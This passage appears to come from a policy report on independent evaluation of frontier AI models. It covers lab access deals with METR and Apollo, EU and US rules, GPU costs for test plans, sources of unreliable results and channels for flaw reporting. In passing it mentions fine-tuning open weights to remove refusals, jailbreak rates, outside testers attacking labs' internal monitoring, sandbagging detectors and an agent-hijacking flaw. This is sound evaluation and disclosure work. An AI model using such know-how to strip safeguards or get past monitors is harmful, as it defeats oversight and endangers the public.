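Evaluators also need enough time to read the evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months give it a much better chance of reading the evidence properly, but the Nightingale researchers cited in EconoTimes'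 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) say access limits might still keep it from reaching a definitive finding.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the resulting dispute has made outsiders more suspicious. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets (NPR's account, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

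Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. Staff who work with assessors now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about what they shared. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, later called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic made its pledge first, on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that in negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both companies feared that assessors would carry secrets to competitors, and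 one idea was to have company employees watch them at work. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

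Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company may still disclose details of a model's design if the matter is important enough. In return, the six evaluators can't share what they learn with other METR researchers, even those working with Anthropic on different projects.

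Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction goes too far. Anthropic's terms give METR much freer contact with staff and a broader subject to evaluate than OpenAI's terms give Apollo.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

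- At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.
- At the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. So Anthropic has come much closer to its promise than OpenAI has, though only with one organisation.

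Redactions can still remove much of the evidence readers need. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* is uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, so its wording is second-hand. It states that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions on risk, but that Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

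In that study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the one it described on 15 October. A later report will show whether the narrower categories leave more evidence unredacted.

All of these agreements depend on the company's willingness to continue. Thezvi's *AI #197* notes that Amodei has since proposed what AI legislation should contain.

### The EU Code of Practice

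The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI signed the Code and describes how it carries it out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. Under one of two exceptions, a signatory may go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't find anyone suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

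The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. The new model must raise no materially different risks, score no higher on suitable benchmarks, and have no known difference that could make it more dangerous. A slightly cheaper version of an existing chatbot might qualify. A developer would have trouble using the exception to release the weights of a model resembling one it had only hosted, because people with the weights can remove the safeguards.

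Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators need. Depending on the test, this can include token probabilities, activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and a version of the model with few safeguards. Evaluators should also have relevant information, such as the standing instructions and earlier results, and enough computing power and engineering help. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Access could range from black-box to white-box, because the signatory has to provide what is appropriate and makes the first judgement about what that is.

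The Code's protection for testers is in Measure 3.5, a separate part on monitoring after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies too. A company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, so evaluators it doesn't know can at least apply.

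The signatory also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure. The signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

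This covers both lawsuits and account closures, which HackerOne's text does not. But it seems to protect only evaluators whom the signatory has accepted, not everyone with an API key. Acceptance would also help someone who wants to test an OpenAI model, because her testing could hardly count as "unsolicited".

A developer can also give evaluators the access required by the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by publishing the model's weights. Mistral was among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Meta is therefore not bound by the code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators, although its licence is the one most likely to make that protection necessary.

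### The AI Act and the Commission's own tests

A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to obey the Act. It must evaluate a model with systemic risk, including by attacking it as an adversary would, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to hire outside evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or for deeper access, including to the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

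An evaluator can't invoke these powers herself. If the Commission appoints her, she has the strongest claim to access of any evaluator in this section, because the developer can't choose someone friendlier. Otherwise the powers don't change her position.

Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork if their licence is genuinely free and open, but they lose that exemption once a model has systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

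6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Llama 3.3 is therefore slightly below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not so risky.

The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download can fall under it, though enforcement abroad is harder. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this wouldn't remove copies of open weights that people already have.

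### American state laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that it used none.

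The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no exemption for open weights or for foreign companies. A large company such as Alibaba could easily meet the revenue test, while a smaller laboratory with an equally capable model might avoid most of the duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, and it doesn't give outside testers a right of access.

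Two California bills concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection might attract an open-weight developer worried about how others use its model, but a certifier paid by the companies it examines would have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, as of 2025, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. The register would have helped companies find auditors without requiring them to accept an audit.

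Illinois SB 315 is aimed more directly at outside audits of the largest developers. How much such a law contributes to safety testing depends on who selects the auditor and whether the auditor tests the model or only checks that the company followed its own framework, which might not involve prompting the model at all. Either way, the law would give work to the auditor the company hires, and a volunteer who wanted to run Plan B would still have to check the licence.

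### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not specify how the reviews should be done, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting.

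OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping this commitment. They may well satisfy it, since the commitment has so little detail. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for more: full independence, broad access to models, and protection for auditors from retaliation by the companies.

The accord's signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish open-weight models. All six signatories are American, so Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not among them.

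| Rule | Outside evaluation | Open-weight developers | Foreign developers | Can an uninvited evaluator test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Yes, if they sign | Yes, if they sign | No, but she can apply |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may impose it | Yes, with systemic risk | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers disclose their practice | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, above the thresholds | No |
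| New York RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, above the thresholds | No |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Voluntary certification | Could take part | Could take part | No |
| White House accord | Promised, without legal force | Those that signed | None signed | No |

### Which developers let outsiders in

In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had worked on outside testing with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. These answers are self-reported and cover one developer's closed model.

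METR has since examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular release, so readers can learn little from Meta's participation about what someone could do with tampered Llama weights.

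OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outsiders attack their internal monitoring. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

Among open-weight developers, OpenAI let METR review its tampering test of gpt-oss, and Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 early. Evaluators depend less on such invitations once the weights are public, but they still need the developer's permission to see its training records or interview its staff.

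## Paying for and running the tests

Once a laboratory is allowed to run a test, it has to pay for the hardware and for people to write good questions. It also has to make sure that a low score reflects the model and not a mistake in running the test.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. The amount is easy to work out:

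memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a quantised model can run on cheaper hardware, though this may reduce its performance. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 includes instructions for loading the model at 8 or 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
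|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| A model of about a trillion parameters | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 525 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The Kimi K3.1 Pro download is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot therefore seems to publish most of the weights at 4 bits already, so an evaluator couldn't save much by compressing them further.

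The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Llama 3.3 uses about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so a conversation at the model's 128,000-token limit takes another 42 GB. The short questions in Plan A need little of this memory, but Plan C's agent keeps a long history of commands and results, and ten runs at once need ten times as much.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Two could barely hold Llama 3.3 at 16 bits, and one of the serving examples on Red Hat's copy of the model card uses four. At 4 bits, the model fits on a single 48 GB card. Eight H100s could hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, but at 16 bits it would need 27, which in practice means four servers with eight GPUs each.

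Many of the largest open models use a mixture of experts, a design that reduces computation but not memory. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model does roughly two calculations per token for every parameter it uses, so a model that uses 32 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token does about 64 billion calculations, less than half of Llama 3.3's 140 billion. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready in memory. An evaluator can keep some in the computer's cheaper main memory, though fetching them slows every reply.

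Fine-tuning for Plan B takes more memory than running the model. Training every weight in the usual way also requires storing gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 TB for Llama 3.3. Most small groups would instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, so Llama 3.3 fits comfortably on a server with eight H100s.

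### Renting, buying or using a host

On 28 November 2026, the market rent per GPU-hour was $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Eight H100s at that price cost $23.60 an hour. The consultancy IntuitionLabs collected much higher hourly list prices for eight H100s: $49.24 from the specialist CoreWeave, $55.04 from Amazon, $88.49 from Google and $98.32 from Microsoft. A university whose purchasing rules tie it to one large cloud company could therefore pay four times the market rate.

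Part of the difference is between asking prices and prices paid. In mid-October, H100 deals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen 160% for H200s and 35% for H100s since the start of the year. A grant based on January's H200 price would now pay for about two-fifths of the planned hours.

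Small rentals can be very cheap. On 3 December the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed a 96 GB card, enough to run Llama 3.3 at 8 bits, at $0.50 an hour. These are the lowest prices on the market, and some of the listings are for shared "community" machines, which are poorly suited to handling hazardous answers or tampered weights.

For light use, a hosted model usually costs less than a rented machine because the host shares its GPUs among many customers. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a consultancy that rented four H200s to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its coding agents. The server cost $440.88 a day, while DeepSeek's own API would have charged between $184 and $223 for the same work. The firm needed five attempts, each with 10 to 15 minutes of loading, to get the model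 running stably, and it paid for the server even when it was idle. A "spot" rental, which the provider can take back at any time, halved the hourly rate. The provider reclaimed that server within minutes of the last test, so an evaluator who uses one risks losing any results not saved as they arrive.

Buying hardware makes sense only for a laboratory that tests all year. UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese news report citing the Japanese business daily Nikkei, puts the cost of equipment to run Kimi K3 at millions to tens of millions of yen. The lower end looks too low for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Renting a server with eight B300s costs $86.80 an hour. If buying one costs $400,000, the laboratory would have to use it for about 4,600 hours, or 192 full days, before saving any money.

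### A budget for the three plans

The computing costs below use prices from late November 2026, except for the July estimate for GLM-5.2 and the undated prices that Tom's Hardware quotes for Claude and DeepSeek.

For Plan A, the evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each, with 500 tokens in each question and 1,500 in each answer. The model reads 0.5 million tokens and writes 1.5 million. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so the total is $32.

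Plan C consists of ten runs of 100 million tokens. An agent resends its whole history at each step, and companies charge much less for text the model has already processed. In the consultancy's logs, about 96% of the text was old, and the model wrote roughly one new token for every thousand it read. If the cyber agent works the same way, a run on Opus 5.5 costs about $37:

(96 × $0.20) + (3.9 × $4) + (0.1 × $20) ≈ $37

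If only 80% of the text were old, the same run would cost about $98, so a group should measure one short run before it commits to ten.

The costs of people and storage are planning assumptions, which a laboratory should replace with its own figures. The assumed rates are $10,000 a month for a researcher and $100 an hour for outside experts. Each biology question takes four hours to write and review, and the simulated network takes 400 hours to build. Electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and each GPU draws 700 watts.

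| Cost | Plan A: biology questions | Plan B: removing refusals | Plan C: simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its API | $32 (Opus 5.5) | No open price for unfiltered fine-tuning | About $370 (Opus 5.5) |
| Open model through a host | $1 to $2 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | No open price for unfiltered fine-tuning | $460 (GLM-5.2) |
| Rented machine | $94 (four H100s for 8 hours) | $566 (eight H100s for 24 hours) | $1,321 (eight H200s for 24 hours) |
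| Own machine, electricity only | $4 | $27 | $27 |
| Outside experts | $40,000 | None, if Plan A's questions exist | $40,000 |
| Researchers | $10,000 (one month) | $20,000 (two months) | $30,000 (three months) |
| Secure storage | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The rented server for Plan B could run either Llama 3.3, which can be tested only with Meta's written agreement, or gpt-oss-120b, whose licence allows the test. The table's figures for Plan C are based on GLM-5.2 fitting on eight H200s. Even if it fits, renting is cheaper than using the host only if all ten runs finish in about eight hours, including the time to load the model.

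On these figures, computing is less than 3% of the cost of any plan. Even if experts and researchers cost a quarter as much, they would still be by far the largest expense. Computing's share grows when a group repeats its tests or chooses a larger model. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model might take 16 B300 GPUs, which together cost about $4,200 a day, and restarting after a mistake would add to the total.

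A $1,000 grant of API credits would therefore cover the computing for Plan A or C but almost none of the work. A hobbyist can avoid the largest cost by using public questions, although these may have been in the model's training data. Writing good private questions takes a lot of work. DualChem, a new chemistry test from the company Scale AI, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. At the rate assumed here, those questions would have cost $240,000.

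Few independent groups can pay for risk evaluations from their ordinary budgets. RAND and METR run a joint evaluation project with a large philanthropic grant from the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED (RAND's *Canary*).

### What makes results unreliable

Most mistakes in running a model make it look weaker than it is. In a risk evaluation, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because readers may conclude that the model is harmless when the test was set up incorrectly.

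Compressed weights are an obvious possible cause of lower test scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the 8-bit version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. To check for errors, CAISI reran two tests that Z.ai had published results for and got the same scores. This is good evidence against a serious fault, but the margin of error on one of the tests, GPQA Diamond, was about 2 points, so a small loss could have gone undetected. The results also don't show how the model performs at 4 bits, where the rounding is much coarser.

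An evaluator needs more questions to detect a smaller fault. If a model should score 90%, she needs about 100 questions on each version for a drop to 80% to reach two standard errors, and about 350 for a drop to 85%.

Hosts serving the same weights may compress them, shorten the text the model can handle, or add their own instructions and filters. CAISI avoided all outside APIs for the Chinese models and warns that tests through such APIs may give different results, especially on safeguards. Scores can also differ between government evaluations. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in a joint British and American assessment later that month. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. A gap of two or three points between scores from different set-ups is therefore weak evidence of a difference between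 models.

A wrong prompt format can do more damage. Developers train a chat model on text with special markers around each turn, and a model that receives the wrong markers may ramble, stop early or ignore its instructions. The wording of a prompt also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without this prompt. On one of those tests, it scored 98.6% with the prompt, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1%, so leaving the prompt out would probably have reversed their order.

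Elicitation means the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability, including good instructions, suitable tools, repeated attempts and enough tokens. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in these choices. Its token limits count each written token in full, each new token read at 23%, and every token read, including repeats, at 2%. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and sends 20 million in all uses:

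100,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 615,000

That exceeds CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified but is within its limit of one million for two other tests. The same agent could therefore fail one task because it reached the limit but pass an equally difficult task with a higher limit.

The final score can also misrepresent what an agent did, so someone has to read the transcripts. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that an agent can appear to solve a task after making a huge mistake. Agents also sometimes do the hard part of an attack but get no credit because they saved the file in the wrong place.

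| Fault | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Compressed weights | Run the same questions at the published precision and the lower one, and try to reproduce a score the developer has published |
| A host that changes the model | Send identical prompts to the host and to a downloaded copy, or to a second host, then compare accuracy, refusals and length of answers |
| Wrong prompt format | Use the template supplied with the weights, print the exact text the model receives, and look for stray markers or answers that stop early |
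| Weak elicitation | Double the token limit and see if the score is still rising, then try different instructions and tools |
| Refusals counted as inability | Label refusals, errors and wrong answers separately |
| Questions the model has seen before | Compare public questions with new private ones of similar difficulty |

CAISI's results show why the last check is worthwhile. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a public science test (91.4% and 90.9%), but GLM-5.2 scored much lower on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test (41.7% against 60.7%). The tests cover different skills, so memorised answers may not explain the whole difference. But Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

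### What government testers have done

In a July 2026 study, Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber skills. It used 70 of its 96 short tasks to allow comparison with older results. Of these, 18 suit someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each model, AISI then found the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between their releases.

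GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, which gives the 4-month figure. The 7-month figure comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The findings cover only cyber skills.

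AISI says it didn't use the developers' own services for the open models, but it doesn't say whether it used outside hosts or its own servers. Its price of $46 per run comes from Z.ai's advertised rates, so a group that ran the models elsewhere might pay more or less.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs, using the settings Z.ai recommends. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound.

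To compare many models, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

The newest published assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reported results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The two institutes must have tested the model on somebody's servers under a special arrangement or through an API, and they ran only a selection of tests because of its "hosting setup".

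Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable closed models did on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but with so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 45%. Its overall cyber score is also less certain than other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

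New American results may be slow to appear. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI, which had published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

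A university group could repeat much of CAISI's work. ExploitBench and GPQA are public, and so is CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI ran its agents with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The group would need to use the same precision, prompts, token limits and number of attempts as CAISI. It couldn't repeat PortBench or the tests of safeguards and hijacking, because CAISI keeps the questions private. It would also have to build its own simulated network for Plan C.

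The comparison with closed models is the hardest part to reproduce. The government institutes ran their capability tests on versions of the American models with the outside safeguards switched off. A university would get the public versions, whose refusals prevented SaferAI from finishing one of its benchmarks.

On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of risk tests it developed with Microsoft and others (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*). It could save a small group months of work, but Nvidia also publishes open models, so it has an interest in which risks the tests emphasise.

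### How far the results apply to closed models

An evaluator who can afford deep tests only on open models can reasonably assume that any dangerous skill she finds in the best one also exists in at least one leading closed model, since those have been several months ahead. She can't assume that a skill found in a closed model also exists in an open one. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its figures don't predict whether or when open models will catch up with them.

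Two models that match on one test may also perform differently on another. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, but in the simulated network it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. An evaluator who used V4-Pro as a stand-in for Opus 4.5 would have badly underestimated how far Opus could get in a long attack.

Safeguard results carry over least from open-weight to closed models, because closed models often have external filters and account monitoring as well as refusal training. A jailbreak rate measured on Kimi therefore can't be used as an estimate for Claude. A model's general ability doesn't predict how well its safeguards work either. In the ranking that UDN describes, Kimi K3 came sixth overall but 33rd for ethics and 70th for withholding inappropriate content.

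Findings about methods are more likely to apply to both open and hosted models. If a detector for deliberate underperformance works on several open models from different developers, it is worth asking a closed developer to try it. An evaluator can use open models to find bad questions, fix the marking and choose a token limit, then run the finished test on a hosted model if its terms allow. This limits the hazardous requests from her account and still lets her measure the hosted model directly, including its refusals.

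## Reporting what was found

An evaluator who has found something dangerous has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when to publish. These decisions depend mostly on whether anyone can still fix the problem.

The company behind a hosted model can usually fix a reported flaw. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. Its trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

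Zhang notes that a company that controls access to a model can update the filters, monitor use, withdraw access or shut the model down. Nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Reporting a finding to the developer still helps, but the evaluator also has to work out who else could limit the harm.

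### What goes into a flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) sets out practices for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an open-source reporting system built after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations.

They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Following the 2025 paper, they accept all kinds of reports. An evaluator can therefore report that a model gives good advice on dangerous pathogens, even though the software is working as designed.

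The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intentions use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it does involve such material, the form sends the reporter to the proper authorities instead, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else fills in six required fields:

- who is reporting, with the option of staying anonymous
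- which system has the flaw
- what type of flaw it is
- a description
- the kinds of harm it could cause
- the date and time

The full form has up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting statistics and plans for publication.

Developers told the team that they need more than a model's name. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people reach it through the website, the API or other companies' products. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should also give the precision of the weights, any changes she made to them, and the host if she used one. She can identify the exact release with a hash, a short code computed from the weight file's contents.

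Testers and developers also need rules on which systems outsiders should assess and how much notice developers should get before publication. Bommasani and colleagues raise both questions but leave the answers to future norms. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has set its own rules on notice. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), it generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may give no notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

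Transluce counts a universal jailbreak as a security vulnerability but decides case by case about most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation. Its definition of a vulnerability also requires a feasible technical fix. The result of a tampering test like Plan B would therefore seem not to qualify, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

Notice periods for ordinary software are getting shorter. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that Claude finds in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The policy doesn't cover flaws in AI models, but the same reasoning may apply to jailbreaks, since attackers can also use AI to search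 for those.

### Where an evaluator can send a report

No single channel yet reaches everyone affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI in July as a demonstration (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It can prepare one report for many recipients, but at launch it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems. The table shows seven of them alongside FLARE-AI.

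| Channel | Systems covered | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8 or 9 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
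| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18 to 20 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All kinds | 7 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | All kinds | 6 | Yes |

All the developers' forms in the survey belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone who finds a flaw in Kimi or Qwen has to look for a contact, and there may not be one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

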